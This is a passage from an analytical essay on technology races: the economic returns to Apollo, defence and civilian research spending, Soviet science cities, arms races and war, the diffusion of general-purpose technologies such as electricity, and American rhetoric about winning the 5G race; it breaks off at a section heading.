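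In the abstract of the published article, Kantor and Whalley write that the Moon programme had "only modest economic effects", whereas in 2023 they had called the effects "meaningful". In both versions they report that the space industries grew but that there were no large technological spillovers. The big change was in their estimate of the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar the government spends, which fell from 1.6 to about 0.3. The 2023 estimate implied that the space race raised output about as much as ordinary government spending in a local area, for which a survey of earlier research gave a multiplier of 1.8. The new estimate is about half or less of the 0.6 to 0.8 that Florida State University, where Kantor works, cites for government spending in general.

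Kantor and Whalley give the new multiplier in their interview but do not explain the revision. One possible reason is that the 2023 calculation scaled value added up to total output, which includes bought-in materials and so makes the multiplier larger. The 2023 version also estimated a return of 77 per cent on NASA's contracts. That estimate used the older output figures, so quoting it alongside the newer multiplier would be misleading. The catalogue entry for the 2023 working paper, *Moonshot*, now also includes the word "modest", which may confuse readers who look it up.

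The method's chief weakness is that it cannot detect a benefit that reached everybody. If Apollo's early orders led to better chips that helped factories all over the country, output also rose in the comparison group, and the calculation would subtract that gain. The productivity measure has a related problem. It uses revenue, so a firm that makes a much better product and sells it for less, as was common in electronics, may appear to have made no progress.

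Kantor and Whalley also left out the work that NASA paid for at universities and did in its own centres, some of which was more basic than the contractors' work. They therefore regarded their spillover estimates as a lower bound. But universities accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the people working for NASA in 1965, so their research would have needed unusually large effects to change the overall result.

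Kantor's explanation is that the Moon landing was a feat of engineering that combined existing ideas and sped them up. Later patents are consistent with this. Gaetani and Whalley (2026), in *Old Space, New Space*, found that American patenting in space technology rose most in the 1990s, two decades after the last Moon landing, mostly in satellites and communications. By then the government had allocated radio frequencies to commercial satellites and begun to license private launches, so firms could expect to make money from their inventions. As Gaetani and Whalley acknowledge, only the timing links these policies to the rise in patenting. Established aerospace firms, many of which had worked for NASA, took out most of the patents, so some of what they learned in the 1960s may have become valuable only when a market appeared.

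### Defence money and private research

Government funding for research may lead firms to spend less on their own research, which is called crowding out, or more, which is called crowding in. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested which happens, using data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and on firms in France.

Private and public research often rise together without any crowding in, for instance when a promising new technology attracts both kinds of money. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence research to isolate changes in public funding that had another cause. For example, a government may pay for more missile research because a neighbour is threatening it, regardless of the commercial prospects of its aerospace firms. The researchers could then test whether private research grew more in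 the industries where defence needs had raised public funding.

On average, 10 per cent more government-funded research led to an extra 5 to 6 per cent of privately funded research. ITIF (2019), an American think tank, reported a figure of 4.3 per cent from an earlier version of the study. The size of the effect therefore depends somewhat on the data and method, but both versions point to crowding in, where public funding increases private research. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. Productivity improved where defence funding had led firms to do more research.

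These percentages can imply very different amounts of money. In 1964, when the federal government paid for two-thirds of American research, raising its spending by a tenth would have increased the remaining third by 5 to 6 per cent, or 25 to 30 cents for each extra public dollar. By 2024 business was spending four times as much as the federal government, and the same percentages would imply two dollars or more. This is a rough guide, since firms probably respond differently as their share of research grows. But it suggests that public money brought in much less private money at the height of the Cold War than a modern reader might assume.

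The main doubt about this evidence is that the estimate may include the effect of a bigger market for weapons. A foreign threat that leads a government to fund more military research usually leads it to buy more weapons too. A firm that expects those orders may spend more of its own money on research to win them, even if it gains nothing from the public research.

### Eight decades of American budgets

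Comparisons between industries or counties miss benefits that reach the whole economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to capture those benefits with national data. The paper's latest version, dated December 2025, covers the United States from 1948 to 2021.

Fieldhouse and Mertens went through the postwar budgets of the Department of Defense, NASA and the three main civilian funders of energy, medical and basic research, and classified every major change in the research money that Congress approved. They kept the changes that were largely unexpected and did not seem to be a response to the state of the economy. The design has no untreated group. They estimated how productivity usually moved in the years after such a change, compared with what other information available at the time would have predicted.

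Unexpected increases in nondefence research raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. An increase that enlarged the government's total stock of research by 1 per cent eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 per cent. Part of this gain came from schools, roads and other public works that states and cities built in the same years, and Fieldhouse and Mertens removed that part before calculating the return on research.

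They estimated a return of 140 to 210 per cent, and simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. They found that 1 per cent more nondefence research capital (the accumulated value of past research) raises output by about 0.06 per cent. That capital averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so 1 per cent of it is 0.039 per cent of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so an extra dollar of research capital adds around $1.50 to output each year. At that rate, government-funded research outside defence would account for at least a fifth of the productivity growth of American business since the war.

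The results for defence research were inconclusive. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign of a lasting rise in productivity within 15 years, and their estimates of the return varied too widely between versions of the model to be useful. Defence research may still have benefits that take longer than 15 years to appear or are too small to detect among everything else that affects a national economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite work by Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who found that sudden increases in military spending raised output and productivity in the long run, apparently because more of the government's money then went to research.

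Even the nondefence result depends on the experience of one country with a few large changes in funding. Public research and productivity both grew quickly in the 1960s and slowed afterwards. Business research and public construction followed a similar path. Fieldhouse and Mertens took care to separate these causes, but a lag of a decade or more leaves plenty of time for something they did not measure to affect productivity.

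### Places that kept their laboratories

Some wartime and Cold War programmes ended abruptly, so researchers can study whether their effects lasted. The research office that Vannevar Bush ran during the Second World War closed soon after the fighting stopped. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places and technologies in which its contracts produced many patents with those in which they produced few. According to the summary of their findings in the podcast listing *The roots of US innovation clusters*, the wartime effort helped to start centres of innovation such as Route 128, the ring of technology firms around Boston.

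The contracts went to places with excellent scientists, and some of those places would surely have done well in the electronic age without the contracts. Gross and Sampat also studied research during an actual war, when scientists left their normal jobs and the armed forces could test a new device within months. A peacetime race over missiles or computers may not have the same effect.

The Soviet Union's science cities offer a harsher test because the state that funded them collapsed. Direct government spending on research then fell by about 75 per cent as a share of Russian GDP, and half of the country's researchers lost their jobs. *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) compares the cities with other Russian towns that were similar when the Soviet government chose its sites. Planners often picked the place that was easier to keep secret,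 so the towns they passed over could be just as promising.

The former science cities are still more innovative and productive than the similar towns, and they have more highly skilled workers, who earn higher salaries. The state later resumed some support for 14 of the 95 cities. When Schweiger and colleagues left those 14 out in their 2018 working paper, the estimated effect on patents fell by about 60 per cent, but the other results hardly changed. The 14 cities may have produced more patents because of the support, or the state may have chosen them because they were already the best. Schweiger and colleagues ruled out differences in the use of public resources as an explanation for the science cities' advantages in general.

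Matching can only account for recorded differences. Party leaders may have favoured a town for unrecorded reasons that also helped it later. Soviet planners also gave the science cities better flats, shops and theatres than other towns, so educated people may have stayed because life there was pleasant. However, Schweiger and colleagues found that firms near a science city were more likely to do research, which suggests that some knowledge spread.

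It is much less clear that Russia as a whole gained. When planners sent a physicist to a science city, they took one from another town. A comparison between towns counts the science city's gain, and the other town's loss, if anything, makes the gap look bigger. American studies that compare places have the same problem, although Kantor and Whalley checked for it. They found that inventors did move towards the space industries, but too few to make the national effect much different from the local one.

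### Why more research need not mean higher productivity

Economists have found that public research spending raised private research spending and that civilian research brought very large returns, but they have found no clear productivity gain from the Moon race. The programmes they studied overlapped. The table shows what grew in each case.

| Public spending | What grew | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
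| NASA contracts | Jobs, capital and value added in space industries | No clear gain |
| Research in OECD industries, driven by defence | Private research | Some gain |
| American nondefence research | Patents, research staff and, slightly, private research | Large gain after 8 to 15 years |
| American defence research | Private research, temporarily | Inconclusive |
| Soviet science cities | Patents, skilled jobs and salaries | Higher than in similar towns |

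Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing research spending, which is a cost, with productivity, which is a result. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent more private research raises productivity by 0.05 per cent. If the government spends 10 per cent more on research and firms respond by spending 5 or 6 per cent more, the firms' extra research raises productivity by about 0.3 per cent. An industry's productivity can change by several times that amount in a year for other reasons. An economist might therefore detect the effect with data on many industries and countries but miss it when studying a single country.

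Firms can also spend more on research without doing much more of it. Training an engineer takes years, so when the government and private firms both want more engineers, some of the money goes into higher salaries. The Cold War programmes employed enough of the world's scientists and engineers for this to matter.

How successful a programme looks can depend on which outcome is measured. In the 2023 version of their paper, Kantor and Whalley found that, in places suited to space work, the rise in patents that NASA owned or paid for was nearly twice as large after the space race as during it. Judged by patents alone, the programme kept producing new ideas for decades. But a patent on a Moon-landing apparatus is of little use to a car factory, and the productivity figures did not improve.

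The studies also cover different periods and countries. According to ITIF, the 2019 version of Moretti and colleagues' paper uses the large increases in defence research after 2001, when private firms did a much larger share of research than in the 1960s. Their data also include countries that could borrow from research done elsewhere, and they found that public funding in one country raised private research in others. A study of American productivity alone would miss any benefit that American defence research brought to firms in France or Britain.

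Crowding in may also be temporary. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research rose after unexpected increases in both kinds of public research. The response to defence money was larger, but it later reversed. Firms may have been preparing for contracts and then stopped when the contracts ended. An economist who measured private research a few years after a military build-up would therefore find crowding in that might have disappeared after 15 years.

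Secrecy is a plausible reason why defence research did less for the rest of the economy, since firms cannot use results they are not allowed to read. The type of work may be just as important. When Congress unexpectedly gave more to defence research, most of the money went into developing and improving products, and businesses did more of the work. More of the extra nondefence money went to basic research, much of it in universities and government laboratories, where results are usually easier for others to use. Because these differences occur together, national data cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

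The findings on NASA are the hardest to reconcile. Most of the extra dollars in Fieldhouse and Mertens's nondefence category went to NASA, yet Kantor and Whalley found no rise in productivity from the contracts that made up most of its spending. Both could be right if the space programme's benefits spread too widely for a comparison between counties to detect. Alternatively, medical and university research may have produced most of the nondefence return, and space spending may have happened to rise at a good time for the American economy. Neither explanation is established, and the second would mean that the Moon race is being credited with the results of other people's research.

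### The value of research and the value of racing

These studies estimate the effect of the spending, not of the rivalry itself. Kantor and Whalley used Soviet technology to predict which American industries would receive money, and Moretti and colleagues used defence needs in a similar way. Both relied on the rivalry because it moved money for reasons unconnected with an industry's prospects. Estimating the effect of racing would require observing the same spending in a United States that had no rival, which is impossible.

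A defender of races can argue that this research would not have been funded without the Soviet Union. This is partly true, since Congress gave science much more money after Sputnik, and it is difficult to imagine a Moon landing in 1969 without a Soviet space programme. On this view, the whole return on the research that a race made politically possible should be credited to the race, including the return on the civilian research that Fieldhouse and Mertens found so valuable.

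But a fair estimate has to subtract what the money would have produced in other uses. If a dollar of ordinary government spending raises output by 60 to 80 cents and a dollar of NASA contracts raised it by 30 cents, then on that measure the country gave up 30 to 50 cents of output for each dollar it moved to the Moon race. The Moon race would compare better with a tax cut that people saved, and worse with medical research that returned more than 100 per cent, but nobody knows what Congress would have done with the money.

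A rival also changes the kind of research a government buys. In a race, officials want results by a deadline, so they favour engineering that combines known techniques. They also classify more of the work, and each side pays to discover things the other already knows. If such work brings lower economic returns, racing would be responsible for the loss. On the other hand, scientists may work harder when they believe their country's safety depends on them, and some historians and economists think NASA was unusually good at coordinating research for this reason. The existing estimates combine all these effects.

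Productivity statistics also leave out the security that governments were trying to buy. If a better missile deterred an attack, its main benefit was preventing a war, which would not appear in any factory's value added. Whalley made a similar point about the Moon landing in his interview, saying that people should judge a mission by "the value of completing the mission". By that standard, weak spillovers are a reason not to justify a military programme as economic policy, but they are not a reason to cancel one that the country needs for its defence.

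### Whether arms races precede wars

If a race made war more likely, the harm would far outweigh any of these returns. Political scientists have used statistics since the 1970s to test whether races make war more likely, and their results conflict.

Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Critics soon questioned whether this pattern was real. Wallace had counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars accounted for most of the wars in his data. Huntington's list of races has the same weakness. Wallace's arms race index could also be high when one state was arming very fast and the other hardly at all.

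When Paul Diehl (1983) combined the linked disputes and required both states to be arming quickly, most of the relationship disappeared. Only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and most of the wars did not follow such a build-up. Michael Horn (1987) proposed another measure, based on how a state's military growth compares with its own long-run average and whether that growth is speeding up. By this measure, a country that always spends heavily does not count as racing.

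In work published from 1997 onwards, Susan Sample applied several of these measures to the same sets of disputes. She found that disputes between major powers were more likely to end in war if both sides had been building up their forces, but only before 1945. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation for the change, because they made war between major powers far more dangerous, but there have been too few such wars since 1945 to be sure.

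The earlier pattern does not prove that arms races cause wars. Governments that expect a war have good reason to arm for it, in which case the expectation of war leads to the build-up. These datasets also include only disputes that occurred, so they would not show cases where a build-up deterred a rival from starting one.

These measures are even less informative about races for new technology, because they are based on military spending or something close to it. An index of rapidly rising budgets could entirely miss the race to build ironclads, because British naval spending fell during it.

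## Long-run comparisons of general-purpose technologies

Fieldhouse and Mertens looked for productivity gains up to 15 years after research spending. A general-purpose technology can take much longer to raise productivity. Factories could buy dynamos, the machines that generate electric current, in the 1870s, but electricity gave American manufacturing its main boost only in the 1920s. Some researchers therefore compare whole countries over several decades to see which gained most from such a technology. These comparisons can capture slow, widespread effects that a study of one programme would miss. But there are few historical cases, and the countries always differ in other ways too.

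### Inventing first or using most

Scholars of international relations usually hold that a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries, known as leading sectors. It innovates first and earns monopoly profits until its rivals learn to copy it. British cotton textiles and German chemicals are the standard examples.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argued instead that the lasting advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. Advanced countries can quickly copy or license one another's inventions, so they differ less in which inventions they have than in how many of their firms use them well. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884. By 1900 the United States had ten times as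 many miles of electric tramway as its nearest competitor, Germany, and by 1913 it could generate more than twice as much alternating current. Its population was also nearly 50 percent larger than Germany's, so its lead in generating capacity per person was smaller, though still large.

The two views lead to different predictions.

| | Leading-sector view | Diffusion view |
|---|---|---|
| When most of the gains come | Early, while the industry is new | Late, after decades of spread |
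| What gives a country its advantage | A monopoly on innovation | Wider use than its rivals |
| Where growth appears | In a few new industries | Across many industries |
| Whom a country should train | The best specialists | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tested these predictions on three periods. For Britain between about 1780 and 1840, the leading-sector view predicts rapid growth driven by cotton and its export profits, while the diffusion view predicts a slower rise as many trades adopted iron machinery. A new process made wrought iron cheap in the late 1700s, but iron goods were never a large share of British exports. In the 2022 Stanford HAI interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, Ding said cheap iron affected growth only from about 1815, after it had led to precision machining and wider use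 of machines. Britain also had more skilled mechanics than France, which could buy the new machines but lacked people to maintain and adapt them.

Between 1870 and 1914 the United States and Germany overtook Britain. The leading-sector view attributes this to new industries such as steel, electricity and chemicals. Germany, for example, made 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes by 1914. Ding found that machine tools explained the American rise better than these industries did. These tools let factories make standard, interchangeable parts, and the method spread from one industry to another. Britain, France and Germany had stronger science and made sophisticated machine tools, but American manufacturers used them more widely. The United States had set up colleges in every state to teach the mechanical arts. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but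 taught them mainly theory, with weak links to industry.

Japan's challenge to the United States between 1960 and 2000 is the most useful of the three cases because the two views predict different outcomes. Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of semiconductors, and many scholars expected it to become the leading economy. The diffusion view predicts that it would fail to do so unless computers spread through the rest of its economy. Japanese GDP per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s and then fell back. Between 2000 and 2005, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan.

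Slow adoption of computers is unlikely to be the whole reason that Japan's economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review of the book that grew out of the thesis, David Kang argued that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and that its governments failed to make necessary reforms. Ding replied that he was comparing productivity, and that Japan's total GDP had in any case reached 71 per cent of America's. His reply addresses Kang's argument about population but not the one about reform.

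Ding left out the American–Soviet rivalry because the Soviet Union led in none of the technologies that either view considers important, so the case would not help to choose between the two views. The Soviet computer programme still fits his argument fairly well, since few potential users knew what they wanted a computer for.

### How much three cases can prove

The choice of technologies is the weakest part of the method. Steam and electricity are the textbook general-purpose technologies, but by Ding's own account both spread too slowly to explain the changes of leadership in their periods. He relies on iron machinery and machine tools instead. This is consistent with his theory, which predicts slow diffusion. But scholars disagree about which technologies are general-purpose, and a researcher with a long list of candidates can probably find one that spread at the right time.

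Daniel Drezner made a related objection, that the theory works only in hindsight because nobody can say in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding pointed to Sergio Petralia's method, which counts how many classes of patent use the vocabulary of a given technology. The method could answer Drezner's objection if researchers used it to make predictions and later checked whether they came true.

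The small number of cases is harder to fix. Ding chose three periods of major technological change, and a new leader emerged in two of them. He chose them deliberately, to trace how technology affects a country's position rather than estimate how often it does. Other scholars had treated these periods as good evidence for the leading-sector view, which makes his results more impressive. His book adds a statistical comparison of software training and computer use in a larger group of countries. This comparison can help show that skills spread a technology, but the claim that spreading it makes a country the leading power still depends on three cases.

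### Electricity in the armed forces

Economic leadership differs from military strength, and a technology might reach armies faster than factories. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, examined this possibility using electricity as a case study. They describe a "general-purpose military transformation", in which a technology improves armed forces through many separate uses, makes the economy better at producing weapons, and has its main effects only after a long delay.

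Many people in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon, such as a destructive ray. It mostly gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns. The dreadnought also depended on electrical communications and range-finding to aim its big guns from a central position. In factories, a separate electric motor for each machine made mass production easier. Electricity was one of many reasons American industry was able to build more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

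Inventors had developed the dynamo by 1866, but even the leading armed forces did not use important electrical innovations widely until just before the First World War, and other armed forces took until the 1920s or later. Radar came into military use only around the Second World War, although it relied on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz had discovered in 1888. Some of the delay was organisational. The United States Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers feared losing authority aboard their own ships.

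Ding and Dafoe contrast this with the submarine, a narrower technology that seems to have spread much faster. The United States Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. However, the length of a delay depends on the starting date. A hand-powered submarine sank a warship in the American Civil War in 1864, and counting from then, the submarine also took about half a century. Radar took about as long counting from Hertz's work, but Britain had a working air-defence system based on it within a few years of starting serious development.

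The delay may also be shorter for technologies that can use existing networks, whereas electricity needed power stations, wiring and redesigned factories. In his 2022 interview, Ding suggested that AI might take four decades to affect national productivity, but he based this on earlier technologies. Existing networks would remove only part of the delay, because firms and armies would still have to retrain people and reorganise work.

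### Why armies needed civilian electricians

Ding and Dafoe found that armed forces depended heavily on civilian industry for electrical equipment and skills. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the United States Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army used direct current in its coastal forts after civilian industry had begun moving to alternating current. Keeping a separate system became expensive, and the army eventually adopted the civilian standard.

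Russia shows what could happen without a strong civilian base. Its forces jammed Japanese radio in 1904, the first demonstration of electronic warfare, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Russian troops also lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages properly. The Germans could therefore read detailed marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

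This is evidence against the idea that general-purpose technologies naturally reduce military inequality. Drezner and the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested that commercial technologies would spread quickly to weaker armed forces and narrow the gap. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a few dynamos is much easier than electrifying an army, so countries with strong civilian industries may extend their lead.

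Ding and Dafoe also use submarines to test whether Russia's electrical problems came from its being poor or badly organised in general. They consider this less likely because Russia had 18 submarines before the war, some of them as good as the best foreign models. This argument is not entirely convincing. A small group of skilled people can build and operate 18 submarines, but an army needs thousands of telephones and trained operators. A poor country may be able to make a few advanced machines even if it cannot equip everyone, as the Soviet Union later did with rockets. The submarines also used electric motors, so they were not a clean comparison with electrical technology.

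Germany's experience with radar shows that a strong industrial base is not enough. German radar was initially more advanced than British radar, but the German navy developed it without sharing information with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to intercept.

### When a technology needs government help

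Private firms often have good reasons to spread a useful technology without government help. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, decide whether a technology deserves attention from the highest levels of government by multiplying its importance by two other factors, externality and nationalisation. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone other than the firm or military service making a decision, so the decision-maker may ignore it. Ding and Dafoe use "nationalisation" to mean how far the externality affects one country more than its rivals, not state ownership.

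Because the factors are multiplied, a technology that scores close to zero on any of them is not strategic:

- **Importance:** A brewing technique might be hard for new firms to learn, but brewing is too small an industry to change the balance of national power.
- **Externality:** Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so ordinary military purchasing is enough.
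- **Nationalisation:** The international fusion experiment ITER would be extremely expensive to duplicate, but its benefits will spread across many countries.

Aircraft engines meet all three conditions. They matter to both the economy and the armed forces, and they cost so much to develop that firms may invest too little without public support. The country that develops the expertise can also keep it for a long time. Nineteenth-century railways qualified for a different reason. They benefited many other industries, and the railway companies could not capture all of those gains. States also have reason to act when an enemy can cut off a supply. Before the First World War, Chile produced nearly 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British navy blocked shipments to Germany during the war.

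Governments have often used much looser definitions. When the United States feared Japanese competition in the 1980s, the Commerce Department's measure of high-technology trade included cash registers and scales. Counting high-technology products instead of whole industries turned a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 into a $3.5 billion surplus. Meanwhile, officials had overlooked the country's dependence on Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for American missiles and rockets. When Avtex announced in November 1988 that it was closing, the government had to negotiate a deal to keep it open. These examples show that applying the criteria would have raised useful questions, but not that following them would have made the United States richer or stronger, which Ding and Dafoe acknowledge they could not test.

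### When early leads last

In some industries, being early brings a lasting advantage. American supercomputer makers used what they learned from each generation of machines to build the next, and their early customers produced a large stock of software. By 1993 they had 85 per cent of the public-sector market in Europe. Steelmaking, by contrast, had become standardised and was much easier to copy. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli similarly argue that much of the knowledge behind stealth aircraft is spread across the organisations that make them, so a rival cannot acquire it just by stealing the blueprints or hiring a few engineers.

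An early lead might also help a country spread a general-purpose technology. The historians Robert Fox and Anna Guagnini found that countries with leading electrical firms could adopt electric power more easily, because people in those firms and in university laboratories learned from each other. Arnulf Grübler, who studies technological change, argues that the country where a technology originates tends to use it most. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen noted that early monopolists could therefore also be the best at diffusion, which would make it hard to tell which advantage mattered. They thought Japan was a strong counterexample, since it dominated production in several fields but used computers less. Japan's experience does show that an early lead is not enough, but one case cannot rule out that it helps.

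In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch argue that a country in a race without a finish line has to stay ahead all the time. They worry that if China briefly caught up with the United States in AI, its leaders might see a chance to attack Taiwan that would soon pass. Ding's work cannot rule this out, because he studied productivity over decades, not decisions made in a crisis. But the history of electricity suggests that a lead in the underlying technology may take a long time to become a military advantage.

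Drezner pointed out that politicians have little reason to invest in something that will take decades to produce benefits. Ding conceded that his advice might be hard to follow, but said governments could at least avoid self-defeating policies, such as turning away foreign students who would add to their supply of engineers.

### Whether it took a war

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan asked whether major technologies would have developed without war or the threat of it. He studied American work on aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space, and concluded that commercial development in each case would have been "substantially delayed" without military and defence-related research and purchasing. He emphasised purchasing because large early orders let manufacturers improve through practice, as they did with the first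 chips.

Ruttan had good evidence that military money mattered. Boeing doubted that jet airliner sales would cover development costs until the company won an Air Force contract for a similar aircraft to refuel bombers. The nuclear power plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, grew out of the Navy's decision to build a reactor for submarines. The Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and the Defense Department's research agency paid for ARPANET, the network from which the internet developed. Ruttan believed that no other organisation at the time was prepared to support that work.

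The length of the delays is much harder to estimate. The *Review article* on Ruttan's book in the Economics of Peace and Security Journal called his research "too casual to support the conclusions drawn" and noted that he had looked only at the United States after the Second World War. Important American technologies of the early Cold War unsurprisingly had military funding, because the Department of Defense dominated federal research spending. Without military funding, other agencies or firms might have paid for some of the same work. A comparison with countries that had smaller armed forces would have helped, although those countries could have borrowed American results.

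Electricity and steam are the strongest counterexamples, because commercial interests drove the early development of both. Ruttan himself said that electric power at first developed entirely in the private sector, and he also named biotechnology as an exception. For more than three decades, private foundations and mostly civilian government agencies paid for nearly all the research behind biotechnology, and defence agencies that later wanted to use it had to turn to university and health laboratories. Major new technologies can therefore develop without the threat of war, although that threat can be effective in getting them funded.

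Some of Ruttan's examples may not be general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft and nuclear technology because these technologies have a much narrower range of uses than electricity or computers. Orders for new American nuclear plants had also stopped by the end of the 1970s. This weakens Ruttan's claim that military spending drove broad economic growth, though it doesn't affect his point that the military sped up the development of both industries.

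Ruttan doubted that private firms would produce the next general-purpose technologies, because they seldom wait ten or twenty years for a return. Electricity fits that claim poorly, and so does AI, which private firms now largely develop. But the government also contributed to AI's success. As Ruttan noted, the Defense Department's research agency had supported work on it since the early 1960s.

A technology's military origins are compatible with Ding's argument about diffusion. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts, which he considers so important to America's rise, came partly from government armouries. Workers at Harpers Ferry made guns this way, and the Springfield Armory became an important source of metalworking machines. But it took private manufacturers and a growing supply of mechanical engineers to spread the method through the rest of American industry.

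## What officials and companies said about winning the 5G race

In the long-run comparisons, the countries that gained most from a new technology were usually those that used it widely, but Americans who called 5G a race tended to argue that a country had to be early. Their speeches, reports and leaked memos are good evidence of what they promised and what they wanted from the government, but weaker evidence of what anyone privately believed. Most of the figures in them are forecasts.

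### What 5G is

5G is the fifth generation of mobile phone networks. A new generation has arrived about every ten years. Each is a set of technical rules that lets one company's phone work with another company's base station, the radio equipment on a mast or rooftop. Companies from many countries agree on the rules in a standards body called 3GPP, so American and Chinese networks follow the same standard. 5G can carry more data than 4G with less delay, but its performance depends heavily on which radio frequencies, or spectrum, a network uses. Low bands, such as 600 MHz, travel far and pass through walls but carry relatively little data. High bands, such as 28 GHz, can carry more than a gigabit per second, but walls, leaves and people block them. Mid bands, mostly between about 2.5 and 5 GHz, are a compromise between speed and reach. American companies began with hybrid networks that added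 5G equipment to their 4G ones, according to *5G Deployment*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

### A network built by the government

In January 2018 Axios obtained slides and a memo by a senior National Security Council official. Its article *Scoop* (2018) reported that the official wanted a single national 5G network to protect the United States against China, preferably one that the government would build and rent to mobile companies.

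The leaked document *Secure 5G* (2018) described winning as becoming the first country with a secure, high-performance 5G network, within three years. One slide warned that China would otherwise win politically, economically and militarily. The document promised that winning would bring 3 per cent economic growth, millions of jobs and a dominant position in the "information domain".

The technical argument for a single network was speed. A network with 100 MHz of mid-band spectrum would offer about 400 megabits per second, while one with 500 MHz would offer several gigabits. Splitting the band between competing companies would therefore lower each network's top speed, but not the total number of customers they could serve. By the document's estimates, a base station could serve 50,000 users in one direction with 400 MHz and 12,500 with 100 MHz, so four networks with 100 MHz each would serve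 as many people as one with 400 MHz.

The official also wanted to cite national security to override local rules about antenna sites, and listed no drawbacks to this. The draft still contained a comment from Nokia, which sells network equipment, on how to move satellite companies out of the desired frequencies.

Few people publicly defended the plan to nationalize 5G. TV Technology's *Axios: Trump Team Considers Nationalizing 5G* reported that all three Republicans on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, quickly rejected it. A senior official told Fortune (2018) that the administration was debating the idea only at a low level. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, wrote in *Building a secure 5G network without nationalization* that the government could protect the network without owning it, and that even European governments that had once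 owned their telephone networks had turned against state ownership.

### The industry's ranking

*The Global Race to 5G* (2018), published in April by CTIA, the American mobile industry's trade association, ranked ten countries by their readiness for 5G. China came first, South Korea second and the United States third. CTIA's president said the United States would not get "a second chance", according to Analysys Mason (2018), the consultancy that produced the ranking. CNN (2018) reported that China was winning, and that the first country with a working network would have a huge advantage in investment and hiring.

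CTIA wanted Congress and the FCC to auction more spectrum and to limit local control over small antennas, which took an hour or two to install but often a year or more to get approved. The ranking gave countries credit for similar policies, so a government could move up the table by doing what CTIA was lobbying for. The trade journalist Scott Bicheno saw the ranking as a lobbying tool. In *CTIA uses China 5G lead to goad Trump into concessions* (2018), he said its message was that whoever goes first gets a big advantage over everyone else.

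The prize for winning the race was supposed to be 3 million new jobs and $500 billion for the American economy. The consultancy Accenture had estimated that companies would create these benefits by investing $275 billion in 5G networks. Its estimate was of the value of building 5G, not of building it before China, so a country that came second would presumably get most of the same benefits.

A year later, CTIA's next ranking put the United States in a virtual tie with China, according to *US, China leading race for 5G wireless* (2019).

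### The regulator and the president

FCC chairman Ajit Pai presented his agency's plan at a White House meeting in September 2018. He repeated Accenture's figures and argued that the first country to deploy 5G would attract investment, talent and innovation (Pai, 2018, *Chairman Pai remarks at White House 5G Summit*). He wanted to sell more spectrum, give cities 60 days to rule on applications for small antennas, and limit the fees cities charged, which ranged from $50 per antenna in Phoenix to as much as $5,000 elsewhere.

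The FCC plan included many other measures, among them the repeal of net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The FCC had already voted for the repeal in December 2017, after a long dispute that was mostly about the existing internet. Calling the repeal a 5G measure gave a controversial policy a new justification.

At the White House on 12 April 2019, President Trump called 5G "a race America must win". He gave the same figures for jobs and growth, and rejected a government-built network because he thought it would be slower and worse. He sometimes meant that the United States should have the most 5G networks, and sometimes that American companies should lead the world in mobile technology. Neither he nor Pai mentioned China. At the event, Pai also announced a $20.4 billion fund for rural internet access, mostly for ordinary broadband.

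To show that the United States was ahead, Trump said it would have 92 5G deployments by the end of the year, compared with 48 in South Korea, the next country. This figure counted local markets, so it favours large countries and does not show how many people in each market can get a signal. In the parts of Sacramento where Verizon had begun selling high-band home internet, for example, its base stations could serve only about 6 per cent of residential addresses.

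### The argument over radio bands

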